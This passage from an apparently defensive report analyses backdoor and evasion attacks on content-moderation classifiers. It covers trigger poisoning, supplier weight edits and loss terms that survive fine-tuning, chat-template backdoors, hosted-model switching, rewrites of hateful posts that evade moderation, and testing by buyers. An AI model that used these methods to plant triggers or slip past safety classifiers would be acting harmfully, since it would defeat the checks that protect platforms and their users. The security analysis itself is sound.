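A simple calculation shows how much the later stages can matter. With OCR, 0.535 of the triggered MAMI memes got past VisualBERT. Suppose that a second model would allow 0.3 of them and that users would leave 0.8 unreported. These last two figures are invented. If the stages are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't make a meme more or less likely to pass another, the share that gets past all three is:

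0.535 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.13

About 128 of every 1,000 triggered memes would stay up. TrojVQA without its trigger word got 21.8% of the memes past VisualBERT, which serves as a rough estimate for hateful memes with no working trigger. The same calculation then gives about 52 in 1,000. By that estimate, the backdoor would more than double the number of hateful memes that stay up, although the platform would still stop most of them.

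The stages are unlikely to be independent. A meme that relies on an obscure reference may get past both models, and few users may understand it well enough to report it. If the platform measured the three rates separately, the true share of memes passing all three stages could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, depending on how much the sets of memes that pass each stage overlap. A shared backdoor could also raise the second rate. If the second model had trained on the same poisoned data and allowed 0.9 of the memes that passed the first, the share would be 0.535 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.39.

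User reports also come too late to prevent all the harm, because somebody has to see a meme before reporting it. If both models check memes before publication, about 16% of triggered memes (0.535 × 0.3) go live under the independence assumption, including those the platform later takes down.

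## Why plant a backdoor when content can be disguised?

Planting a backdoor is slow and may not work, so it is usually easier to disguise the post. This technique, called evasion, alters an input so that an unpoisoned model misjudges it.

### How well evasion works

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (February 2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested Perspective, a Google service that had recently begun scoring comments for toxicity. They made small changes to the abusive words in nine insulting phrases from the service's website. The scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%, although a person could still read every insult. The researchers used only the public demonstration page.

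Six years later, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023), in *No offence, Bert*, left the insult as it was and added text meant only for the classifier. This changed the outputs of most of the models they tested, in English and seven other languages. As they added more text, one OpenAI moderation model's score fell from 0.64 to 0.27, but Perspective's fell only from 0.90 to 0.85.

Current moderation models are still vulnerable to disguised content. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to rewrite hate speech generated by language models, and the best tool succeeded about 97% of the time. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on OpenAI's newer moderation model, omni-moderation, and found it only slightly more robust than the old one. Even the weakest attack got 71% of hateful texts past it, or 67% on a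 fairer sample that left out texts the older model had missed before any rewriting. After reading a small number of the weakest attack's successes, Becker and colleagues judged that 80% were still as hateful as the originals, which would mean that about half of the hateful texts got through without becoming less hateful.

The largest of these tests, *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), used 5,002 real posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. Seven leading language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 38.4% of these posts as written. Another language model then rewrote the posts over 12 rounds, using the moderating model's answers to refine its rewrites. The miss rate rose to 80.3%, counting only rewrites that an automatic check judged still recognisably harmful. The check was strict. When people read 166 rewrites that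 had passed moderation but failed the check, they found 128 still harmful.

These figures probably overstate what an ordinary user could do. The posts had already fooled one moderation system, and the rewriting model could read the moderating model's reasons for each decision, which a platform wouldn't normally reveal. Success also depended heavily on the rewriting model. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard rewriting model succeeded 73% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 12%, mostly because GPT-5.5 refused or wrote something harmless.

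### The two attacks compared

| | Backdoor | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Lasts until the platform trains on the poisoned data | Can take minutes |
| Access | Training data, then posting | Posting; seeing scores helps |
| Reliability | Unknown until the classifier is running, then often high | Often high, but varies with the topic and the classifier |
| Reuse | One trigger works in many posts | One kind of disguise often works in similar posts |
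| Secrecy | Ordinary tests don't reveal it | Failed attempts are visible to the platform |
| Readability | The message stays as written | The disguise can blur or change the message |
| After retraining | May survive if the poisoned data stays; otherwise the attacker has to start again | May stop working, but the attacker can try another disguise at once |

The biggest practical difference between disguising content and planting a backdoor is access. In Grosse and colleagues' survey of AI practitioners, 34.6% of respondents gave outsiders enough access for evasion without knowledge of the model, while 4.7% gave them enough for a backdoor. Query limits can still hinder evasion, since about 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries and most of the attacks that Becker and colleagues tested needed more than 100 per text. On Perspective's free service, which accepts one request a second,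 100 queries take less than two minutes. By contrast, the data poisoner in the earlier cost example wrote 850,000 posts without getting a backdoor.

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a local copy of the classifier on its outputs and testing disguises on the copy. Shen and colleagues found that this made attacks 13 to 21 times more efficient. Becker and colleagues used up to about 7,300 examples to make copies that agreed with the originals on 92–95% of texts.

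Some disguises work without any testing on the target. Security researchers told the maintainer of KoalaAI Text-Moderation, a downloadable moderation model, that it accepted 66% of malicious requests to image generators (*diverse derived malicious prompts bypass KoalaAI Text-Moderation*). After they reworded the requests, without tuning the wording to this model, it accepted 90%.

Attackers can also reuse a disguise. Hosseini and colleagues found that a change to a word that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of changes. Jian and colleagues developed each rewriting method for a group of about 22 similar posts. Rewrites developed against one moderation model got past another 49–55% of the time, but the other models had missed 32–37% of the original posts, so rewriting raised the rate by only 14 to 21 percentage points.

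Retraining helps against evasion mainly when the new training data contains the same kind of disguise. Berezin and colleagues measured a classifier by its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. One form of disguise lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.44, and training on disguised examples raised it to 0.82. But a classifier trained on one form caught only 68% of toxic comments disguised in another. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one and rose slightly for the other two.

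Once the platform knows the trigger, it can disable the backdoor more easily by training the classifier on correctly labelled harmful posts that contain the trigger. The attacker would then have to poison the data again with a new trigger, whereas someone using evasion could try a different disguise the same day.

### What a trigger still offers

Evasion is usually the better choice for an attacker who only wants their own posts to stay up, because it is quicker, takes less access and is easier to replace when it fails. One backdoor trigger can work for any number of posts and users, but people can share disguises too. Each new user of a trigger also makes the platform more likely to notice the pattern, which would make the trigger useless to everyone.

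A better reason to use a trigger is that it leaves the message intact. One of the methods Becker and colleagues tested, which paraphrased the whole text, needed only 16 queries on average. But of the ten results they read from its Perspective tests, five no longer targeted the same group and four were no longer hateful. Another method replaced individual words and could be set to keep the names of groups. This setting preserved the meaning better, but it lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points and required a third more queries. A trigger would suit someone who wants to spread an exact slogan, a person's name or a picture that has to remain recognisable.

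Evasion also works better for some content than for other content. In Jian and colleagues' tests, it succeeded about 90% of the time for gambling and fraud but 62.5% of the time for abuse. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that toxicity classifiers' vulnerability to altered text varies substantially with the group the text is about. A backdoor could be more consistent, because the classifier has learned to respond to the trigger. Backdoors will also become more attractive by comparison if platforms get better at recognising disguised content, because training a model on disguised insults doesn't teach it anything about a trigger it never sees with the correct label.

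### Who would accept the delay?

Spam sellers have the least to gain from a backdoor. Evasion works especially well for what they post, and they need quick returns from accounts that may not last long. A trigger would be worth much to them only if it appeared in huge numbers of posts, which would make it easy to spot. Some spammers attempt poisoning, as in the Gmail case, but apparently without a trigger.

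Organised harassment groups have more reason to be interested in backdoors, because disguise works less well for abuse and can weaken an insult. These groups can also produce a lot of material. Shen and colleagues describe bots running GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from 4chan, that wrote 15,000 posts in one day, around 10% of the site's total. If a platform trained its classifier on randomly chosen posts, a group posting on that scale could supply a large share of the training data. The group would still need its posts to get the right labels, and a large group would struggle to keep a trigger secret. By contrast, the people behind Operation Google could use their code words immediately and announce them in public.

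A state could more easily wait to use a backdoor. It might save the trigger for the few days around an election or a military operation, when getting certain posts through would matter most, and it might be able to influence a company that supplies data or models. This is speculation about motives and resources, though, and a state could also use evasion.

Insiders may already have the access that outsiders lack, but many don't need a backdoor. A moderator who wants a particular post to stay up can often just approve it. If a language model makes the final decision after receiving a reviewer's feedback, the reviewer can mislead it. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models judge posts and then gave them false feedback in the style of a human annotator. On one dataset, the most damaging kind of feedback reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy on hateful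 posts from 78% to 56%. But an insider who planted a backdoor could keep using it after leaving the company, and no record would show them approving the posts.

### Getting other people's posts removed

Evasion only works on posts the attacker can edit. To get a rival's or a minority's posts removed, an attacker has to influence the classifier, for example with a backdoor, or influence the reviewers or the reports they receive.

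Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Detection*, tried to use a backdoor to make abusive-language classifiers less fair. They added a trigger to harmless training examples associated with a minority group and changed the labels to "abusive". The attacker they assume can change labels and knows the target model's structure, but not its weights. They measured overall accuracy and the gap between two groups in the share of posts the classifier flagged.

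On a dataset of toxic comments, the attack widened this gap from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points for a BERT-based classifier and lowered its accuracy from 73.6% to 65.2%. For a classifier designed to treat the groups equally, the gap grew from 1.1 to 11.2 points.

These results are weak evidence that an attacker could silence a minority without being noticed. A platform would probably notice an 8-point fall in accuracy. The classifiers were also poor to begin with. About 27% of the comments were toxic, so a model that flagged nothing would have been right about 73% of the time. Liang and colleagues don't report how often harmless posts with the trigger were flagged, and the gap they measured doesn't show which group was treated worse.

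Liang and colleagues found that rare words generally worked better as triggers than variations on ordinary words describing the group. But people don't put an attacker's rare word in their own posts, so the most effective triggers are of little use for getting those posts removed.

False feedback could be a simpler way to get posts removed. Most models that Lu and colleagues tested were easier to push into condemning harmless posts than into allowing hateful ones. On a dataset that emphasises implicit hate, one kind of feedback reduced four models' accuracy by an average of 70% of its original value on harmless posts and 23% on hateful ones. Llama-3.1-8B was easier to push the other way. Instructions to resist such feedback reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

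Even if a backdoor did remove a minority's posts, the platform might not suspect an attack, because classifiers make similar mistakes on their own. Becker and colleagues found that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. They traced the problem to the thresholds they had chosen. A platform that saw the same pattern would probably look for a bad threshold or biased training data before looking for a trigger.

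### Has anyone found one in use?

A search of research preprints found papers on planting and detecting backdoors, but no documented case of a trigger backdoor in a moderation classifier that a platform was using. The search didn't cover news stories or companies' incident reports, so a published case may still exist. Lack of research interest can't explain the result, because the study of backdoors grew from its infancy into an established field during the TrojAI research programme, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

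*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines alleged "real-world" attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some were demonstrations by academics, carried out without malice and sometimes against systems in use. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites another group of researchers, who hold that "Real attackers don't compute gradients" because they couldn't identify one who did. This suggests that attackers prefer simple methods, but it doesn't rule out backdoors, because dirty-label poisoning doesn't require gradients.

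How much the lack of reports tells us depends on how likely someone would be to find a backdoor and report it. Let *p* be the probability that a classifier has a backdoor, before considering the lack of reports, and *d* the probability that a backdoor would come to light if there were one. If nobody reports backdoors that don't exist, then:

probability of a backdoor given no report = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

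Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10%. If *d* is 90%, the lack of a report lowers the probability to about 1%. If *d* is 5%, the probability is still about 9.5%.

For moderation classifiers, *d* is probably low. Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor, and a harmful post that gets through because of a trigger looks like any other mistake. In tests by Jian and colleagues, the leading models missed more than a third of the original posts with no known backdoor involved. A company that found a trigger might keep it secret, to protect its reputation or to avoid telling others how to use it.

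The more often an attacker uses a trigger, the more likely someone is to discover it. User reports exposed the posts in *EvoHarmBench* and could also expose posts with a trigger, but someone would then have to notice that many of the missed posts shared the same odd feature. That would be much easier if the trigger appeared in thousands of spam posts than if an attacker had used it only twice, because investigators would have more examples to compare.

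## What can the supplier of a model do that a data poisoner cannot?

A data poisoner has to get examples past a platform's selection and labelling, then hope that training on them creates a backdoor. A model supplier avoids both problems because it trains the model itself and delivers it finished. Many platforms now have to choose a new supplier because the best-known free moderation service is about to close.

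### Where platforms get their models

Perspective, the toxicity scorer run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, will shut down on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, including comments for the New York Times and Vox Media. Jigsaw will not provide direct migration support (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*), so customers have to find a replacement themselves. On the support site for Discourse, a program for running online forums, someone asked whether to switch to general language models, and the answer was yes (*Discourse Google Perspective API*).

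Some alternatives to Perspective are hosted, like OpenAI's moderation service, and others are free to download. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the most used open alternative is Detoxify, which was trained on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. ROOST, a non-profit that launched in February 2025, supports a community around newer open-weight models. The first of these models was OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the release a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", which Perspective's customers did not have.

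ROOST has since added models from Roblox, Zentropi, Musubi and others. Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, classifies text and images and is small enough to run on a single graphics card. The platform writes its rule as a yes-or-no question, and the model returns the probability of "yes". Ponak says in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that the vast majority of open-weight safety models released or added to the community in 2026 let the platform supply its own policy in this way.

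Older classifiers with fixed categories still seem to be much more popular. Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025) reported 50.8 million downloads in 28 days for FalconsAI, the NSFW image classifier that Cerreta and Costa repurposed. In June 2026, Falconsai's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification* page listed about 6.2 million monthly downloads, an eighth as many. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page listed 5,595 monthly downloads for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model in August 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of how many platforms use a model, because one automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times.

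There is no sign that anyone has planted a backdoor in any of these models. But a supplier with many customers could attack all of them with a single trigger, while a data poisoner usually has to attack each platform separately.

### Training for the trigger and editing the weights

In the toy classifier, a data poisoner needed about 29 examples to push the rare token's weight down to −2, but a supplier can set it to −5 by editing the model file.

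Editing a real network is harder because each weight affects many answers, but it is possible. In one test in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) replaced the numbers that represent a few rare words inside BERT with numbers typical of words that express praise, without training on poisoned examples. After the model was fine-tuned for sentiment classification, as a buyer would do, adding one of the rare words to negative reviews made it classify 39% of them as positive, compared with 6% for an unedited model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, BadEdit, which changes selected layers of a large language model and needs only a little clean data to guide the edits.

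A supplier can also change what the training procedure tries to achieve, by adding a separate term for the trigger to the loss:

total loss = loss on ordinary posts + *λ* × loss on posts with the trigger

The number *λ* sets how much the trigger matters. A data poisoner can increase the trigger's influence only by supplying more examples, but a supplier can raise *λ*, check both clean accuracy and attack success, and adjust it again. Pallakonda and colleagues found that attack success can vary widely between otherwise identical training runs. A supplier can therefore train several models and deliver the best one, while a data poisoner has to accept the result of the platform's own run.

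A supplier with this much control can also try to hide the backdoor, and researchers have proved that for some kinds of model a buyer can't feasibly detect it.

### Changing what surrounds the weights

The supplier may also choose the architecture. It could add a small branch to the network that overrides the score when it detects a certain pattern. Retraining normally changes a network's weights but not its layout, so a branch with fixed weights could survive even if the buyer retrained everything else from scratch. A buyer who loads the weights into a standard architecture from a trusted source would leave the branch out.

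A language model usually also comes with a template, a file that arranges the instructions and the content into the format the model learned during training. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker can put in this file without access to the training or to the servers that run the model. An altered template could add an instruction to allow the post whenever a trigger appears. Inspecting the weights wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because they would be identical to the genuine ones. BERT-style classifiers don't use such templates, but many new moderation models are language models that read a policy, so this attack matters more for moderation now.

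Customers of a hosted service can't see the code around the model. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from the published documentation. Nobody has suggested that this was malicious, but a customer who tested only short comments would not have discovered it. A dishonest host could use a rule on the server to replace the score whenever a trigger appeared, without needing a backdoor in the model.

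### Changing a hosted model after the test

The host can also replace the model after the customer has tested it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much an honest service can change. In February 2023, they resubmitted about 99,000 texts that Perspective had scored before September 2020. The number with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

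These changes also affected comparisons between other systems. Rescoring the same outputs moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd in a public ranking of 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain some of the larger shifts, and Perspective's operators had warned that they couldn't notify users of every update. Hartmann and colleagues add that customers could not stay on an older version.

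A host's freedom to update its model is often useful, but it would also let a dishonest host switch on a backdoor for a single day. The host also knows which account sent each post, so it could give correct answers to the account a platform uses for testing and different ones to the account that handles live posts. A data poisoner can do neither, because the backdoor has to be in the model that the platform tests.

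### Backdoors that survive the buyer's fine-tuning

A buyer who downloads a model can freeze it or fine-tune it on clean posts. Fine-tuning may not remove what the supplier planted, because it mostly changes the parts of the model that the new examples activate.

In the toy classifier, suppose the supplier has set the rare token's weight to −5 and the buyer then trains on ordinary posts. None of these posts contains the token, so its weight stays the same. The harmful word's weight may rise from 3 to 4, but a post with both the word and the token then scores −1 + 4 − 5 = −2, which gives a 0.12 probability of harm. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform would catch the post only if the harmful word's weight reached 6. At that weight, an ordinary harmful post would have a probability of 0.99, and training would have almost no error left to correct.

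In a neural network, posts with and without the trigger share many weights, so fine-tuning can affect the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues approximate the effect of one training step with the same product of gradients that TracIn uses:

change in trigger loss ≈ −*η* × (gradient for the trigger · gradient for the buyer's task)

If the product is negative, the trigger's loss rises and the backdoor gets weaker. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalized negative products in the loss, and combined this penalty with their edits to the rare words. They had to estimate the buyer's gradient, using either the buyer's own dataset or a substitute.

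They tested this on a BERT toxicity classifier, adding three trigger words to each toxic post. The table gives the share of these posts that the classifier labelled non-toxic after the buyer fine-tuned it on clean data. "Harsher" means a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

| Data available to the supplier | Buyer's fine-tuning | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned training only | With the penalty and edits |
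|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's dataset | Usual | 7.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Jigsaw comments | Usual | 7.3% | 74.2% | 96.7% |
| Twitter posts | Usual | 7.3% | 79.5% | 100% |
| The buyer's dataset | Harsher | 13.9% | 56.7% | 100% |
| Jigsaw comments | Harsher | 13.9% | 57.1% | 81.7% |
| Twitter posts | Harsher | 13.9% | 49.6% | 91.3% |

The last two columns roughly compare a data poisoner with a model supplier. Poisoned examples alone produced a backdoor that often lost much of its effect, while control of the loss and weights kept the effect above 80% in every case. The comparison probably understates the difference, because half of the examples in the poisoning dataset contained the trigger, far more than an outsider could usually arrange. The buyer would have had little reason to suspect the classifiers with the strongest backdoors, since their F1 scores were 78.7 to 80.9, compared with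 79.3 and 80.2 for the unpoisoned ones.

The attack was weaker on spam, where it changed only 58% of answers without harming the classifier's normal performance. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam emails contain so many obvious signs of spam that a few added words can't outweigh them.

They also used the names of five technology companies as triggers for positive sentiment, with a 100% success rate. This suggests that a supplier could link a name people already use to the answer it prefers. An attacker would need such a trigger to get other people's posts removed. But a buyer's own data would often contain a common name, and training the model on that data might undo the link.

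### What later work found

BERT is an old model, and later researchers have strengthened the attack and found limits to it. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) put the backdoor in a network's first layers because ordinary fine-tuning tends to overwrite the later ones.

Cui and colleagues tested whether backdoors in current types of language model survive several rounds of fine-tuning when the attacker doesn't know the later tasks. Established attacks lost 50–70% of their effect. The researchers then searched for a trigger that would align the backdoor's gradient more closely with the ordinary task's gradient, so that clean training would reinforce the backdoor. This attack kept more than 99% of its effect.

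In one comparison, the similarity between the two gradients was 0.20 for a standard backdoor and 0.60 for theirs, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. After clean fine-tuning, the standard backdoor's success fell from 100% to 70%, while theirs stayed at 100%. Even a similarity of 0.20 should have helped the backdoor according to the one-step formula, so the formula is only a rough guide to a full training run.

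A backdoor can start working because of the buyer's fine-tuning. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image models and then, before release, trained the models to suppress the trigger's effect. Fine-tuning on clean data restored the effect. So even a buyer who knew the trigger and tested the downloaded model with it before fine-tuning would probably see nothing wrong.

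The strongest results depend on how we count successes. On slides of tissue that might contain tumours, the usual attack success rate was 92%, but this included images that already belonged to the target class. The rate fell to 72% when Jin and colleagues counted only answers that the trigger had changed. On satellite photographs, where the buyer's dataset differed from the attacker's, this stricter rate was 87%, compared with 18% for the best earlier attack of the same kind.

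This attacker has to anticipate the buyer's task and have some similar data. That would be a serious obstacle with a general-purpose image model, but the supplier of a hate-speech classifier can easily guess what buyers will fine-tune it to do. However, Jin and colleagues didn't test moderation and found some models harder to attack than others.

Fine-tuning on a different task can do more damage to a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted one that made a language model reveal its hidden instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% when they started from a clean model, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the remaining backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors in models that use tools survived extensive fine-tuning,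 even on data from the same source with the malicious examples removed.

Fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor that came from poisoned data, as Souly and colleagues also found, but a buyer can't rely on it to remove a backdoor that the supplier designed to survive it. Almost half of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey fine-tune models from third parties.

### Learning from a supplier's answers

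A platform may avoid using the supplier's weights by sending its own posts to the supplier's model and training a new classifier on the outputs. A backdoor with an ordinary trigger, such as a rare token, would usually not carry over to the new classifier. If none of the platform's posts contains the token, the new classifier's training data has no examples of how the supplier's model responds to it.

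*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) avoids this problem by using a trigger that some ordinary inputs already contain. The original model treats those inputs differently, so a model trained on its answers to clean data learns the same rule. The researchers developed the method to let owners recognise copies of their models, but a dishonest supplier could use the same idea. The trigger would have to occur naturally in the platform's posts, so users would also be more likely to activate it by accident.

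Unintentional errors already spread in a similar way. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, trained new models on those labels, and then used Perspective to evaluate the new models. Any error the new models had copied from Perspective would have looked correct.

### A hidden face-recognition function

A supplier can also give a model a second function unrelated to letting posts through. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) studied proposals to check images on people's phones before encrypted messaging apps send them. The software would compute a perceptual hash of each image and compare it with the hashes of known illegal images. Modern versions use a neural network to compute the hash, and whoever trains that network decides which images count as similar.

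Jain and colleagues trained ten networks only to recognise copies of images. They trained another ten with a loss that also rewarded giving similar hashes to different photographs of one chosen person, with a different person for each network.

| Median result | Copy detection only | With the hidden function |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-detection score | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| New photographs of the target matched | 1.2% | 67.2% |
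| New photographs of other people matched to known photographs of the same person | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The networks with the hidden function did their official job just as well. They also hadn't become general face-recognition systems, so an auditor who tried a few random faces would have found nothing unusual. An auditor who knew whom to look for and had photographs of that person could have found the function easily.

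The attacker also needs the database to contain an image that the target's face will match. Jain and colleagues showed that adding a single image would be enough. They changed a picture very slightly so that its hash matched the target's, while a person would still have seen the original picture. They used photographs of dogs in place of illegal material. The attacker would therefore need influence over both the network and the database, as well as access to the flagged images. The researchers have in mind a government agency, which might obtain all of this by law.

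False alarms wouldn't necessarily expose the hidden function. On 1.4 million ordinary images, the full system wrongly flagged about 2,774 per million with the hidden function and 2,873 without it. At 4.5 billion images a day, the volume Jain and colleagues give for large encrypted services, either version would produce roughly 13 million false alarms daily, so a real operator would need a much stricter setting. In tests, the hidden function still worked at stricter settings, though its success varied widely between targets.

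A data poisoner might get some mislabelled faces into the training set, but could neither choose the loss that makes both functions work nor add the matching image to the database.

### Who planted the backdoor?

A backdoored model may come from a dishonest supplier, from an honest supplier that has passed on someone else's backdoor, or from someone other than the named supplier.

A dishonest supplier can do everything described so far. It can also prepare for the buyer's tests, because it often knows which public benchmarks buyers use. Its main constraint is its reputation, which matters more to an established company than to an anonymous account.

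Even honest suppliers depend on data and models from others. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes combining public safety datasets with text written by a language model and general image collections, then merging two fine-tuned versions with the original model. Mistral also used another model to filter out mislabelled images. Its openness about the process makes outside scrutiny easier. Falconsai fine-tuned a Google image model on about 80,000 images, but the collection is proprietary, so buyers can't check it. These are normal ways to build a classifier, but a poisoned example could come from many places without the supplier's knowledge.

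If that happened, the attacker would still be a data poisoner, with no control over the loss or the weights. The backdoor would be more likely to fade when the buyer fine-tuned the model. The supplier would also have good reason to help investigate, and could search the training data, which a buyer usually can't.

An impostor can alter a copy of a trustworthy model and publish it. Kurita and colleagues suggest that an attacker could pretend to offer a mirror of a well-known model, or a version adapted to a particular field. Unofficial copies are common for legitimate reasons, since people routinely compress models to run on cheaper computers, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. One example is *Shieldstral 1.0 3B INT8*, a community conversion openly described as unaffiliated with Mistral.

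The buyer of an exact copy can compare its cryptographic hash with one the original supplier has published. This doesn't work for a compressed copy, because compression changes the stored weights and therefore the hash. A digital signature can show who made the compressed copy, but not whether that person is honest. Kurita and colleagues likewise point out that a hash is only as trustworthy as the source that publishes it. Downloading from the official page protects a buyer from impostors, but not from a backdoor that the official supplier planted or inherited.

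### Malicious code in a model file

People sometimes use "backdoored model" to mean a file that attacks the computer that opens it, which is a different problem. Some older formats, including Python's pickle format, can contain instructions that run as soon as the file loads. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), security researchers have found malicious files of this kind on public model-sharing sites. Such code could steal a platform's data or take over a server without a trigger or even a working model.

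A backdoor in a moderation classifier's weights can only change the score, so it is less dangerous to the rest of the platform's systems but much harder to find with ordinary security tools. In the toy classifier, the backdoor is the number −5 in a list of other numbers, which is not malicious in itself.

The safetensors format prevents the loading attack by storing the weights without executable code, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that this doesn't address malicious behaviour by the model. Scanners on the main sharing sites look mainly for unsafe code, so they can miss an altered template or a backdoor in the weights. When a site marks a model file as safe, a buyer should take this to mean that the file is safe to load, not that the model's answers can be trusted.

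### Hosted, downloaded or fine-tuned

The buyer's exposure depends on which of these risks its form of deployment allows.

| | Hosted service | Downloaded and run unchanged | Downloaded and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after testing | The supplier can make them at any time | Only when the platform installs an update | Only when the platform updates or retrains |
| Supplier's backdoor | Can appear and disappear | Stays as delivered | May weaken, survive or become active |
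| Malicious code in the file | Would run on the supplier's servers | Can run on the platform's servers | Can run on the platform's servers |
| Altered copy from an impostor | Unlikely if the platform connects to the real service | Possible | Possible |
| Poisoned posts from the platform's users | Matter only if the supplier trains on them | Can't change the weights | Can add another backdoor |
| Supplier's view of the posts | Sees every post and the customer's account | Normally none | Normally none |
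| If the supplier closes | The platform loses the model | The platform keeps its copy | The platform keeps its copy |

A dishonest supplier has the most power when it hosts the model itself, which also leaves the customer with the least evidence. If a platform suspects that a hosted model treated certain posts strangely last month, it may no longer be able to test that version. A downloaded file stays available, and if one buyer finds a backdoor in it, every identical copy has the same backdoor. However, hosting spares the platform the risk of opening an unsafe file, and a small forum may not have the staff or computers to run a model itself.

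If a platform uses a model that reads a written policy and doesn't fine-tune it, users' posts can't affect the model's weights, but the platform also skips training that might have weakened a supplier's backdoor. Ponak notes that researchers are still working out how closely these models follow a platform's policy rather than the judgments they learned in training. A supplier could use those judgments to influence decisions without a trigger, but the effect would appear across many ordinary posts, so the platform would have a better chance of noticing it.

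## Can a buyer find a backdoor by testing the model?

As the toy classifier showed, a high score on ordinary test posts can't rule out a backdoor, because those posts don't contain the trigger. A larger test set doesn't solve the problem. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen test posts contains the trigger, the platform can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of its ordinary posts do. But that estimate covers only accidental uses of the trigger, and an attacker will add it on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The bank checks the classifier on a random sample of data, while the company secretly sells applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval.

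### How many inputs would a buyer have to try?

The simplest search starts with 200 harmful posts that the classifier correctly flags. The buyer adds a candidate trigger to each post and counts how many the classifier now allows. The table shows the work involved if the classifier has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and processes 1,000 queries a second.

| Length of trigger | Candidates | Queries on 200 posts | Time |
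|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 10 million | 2.8 hours |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 500 billion | 16 years |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^16 | 790,000 years |

The buyer can save work by first trying each candidate on 5 posts and keeping those that change at least 3 answers. A trigger that works 90% of the time would pass this round about 99% of the time. The round takes only 250,000 queries for single tokens but would still take about 20,000 years for three-token sequences. Searching through tokens also doesn't cover triggers such as a writing style or a mark in an image.

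Backdoors in language models often don't need the exact trigger, which makes them easier to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single token from a longer trigger is enough. For those models, a buyer only has to test 50,000 single tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes backdoored models that also responded to words other than the planted trigger, and the trigger's position made little difference. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a supplier can deliberately train a model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

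### Testing with queries alone

A customer of a hosted service can only send inputs and read the answers. The single-token search would take almost four months at one request a second, and the host could change the model in the meantime.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes a way to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger or having a clean model for comparison. The tester prompts a language model, then repeatedly feeds its response back as the next prompt. Each round is meant to push the model closer to its training data, including any malicious patterns. In tests on several open-weight models, this exposed backdoors more reliably than repeating a fixed prompt. The method wouldn't work on a classifier that returns only scores, because there is no text to feed back.

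### Reconstructing the trigger

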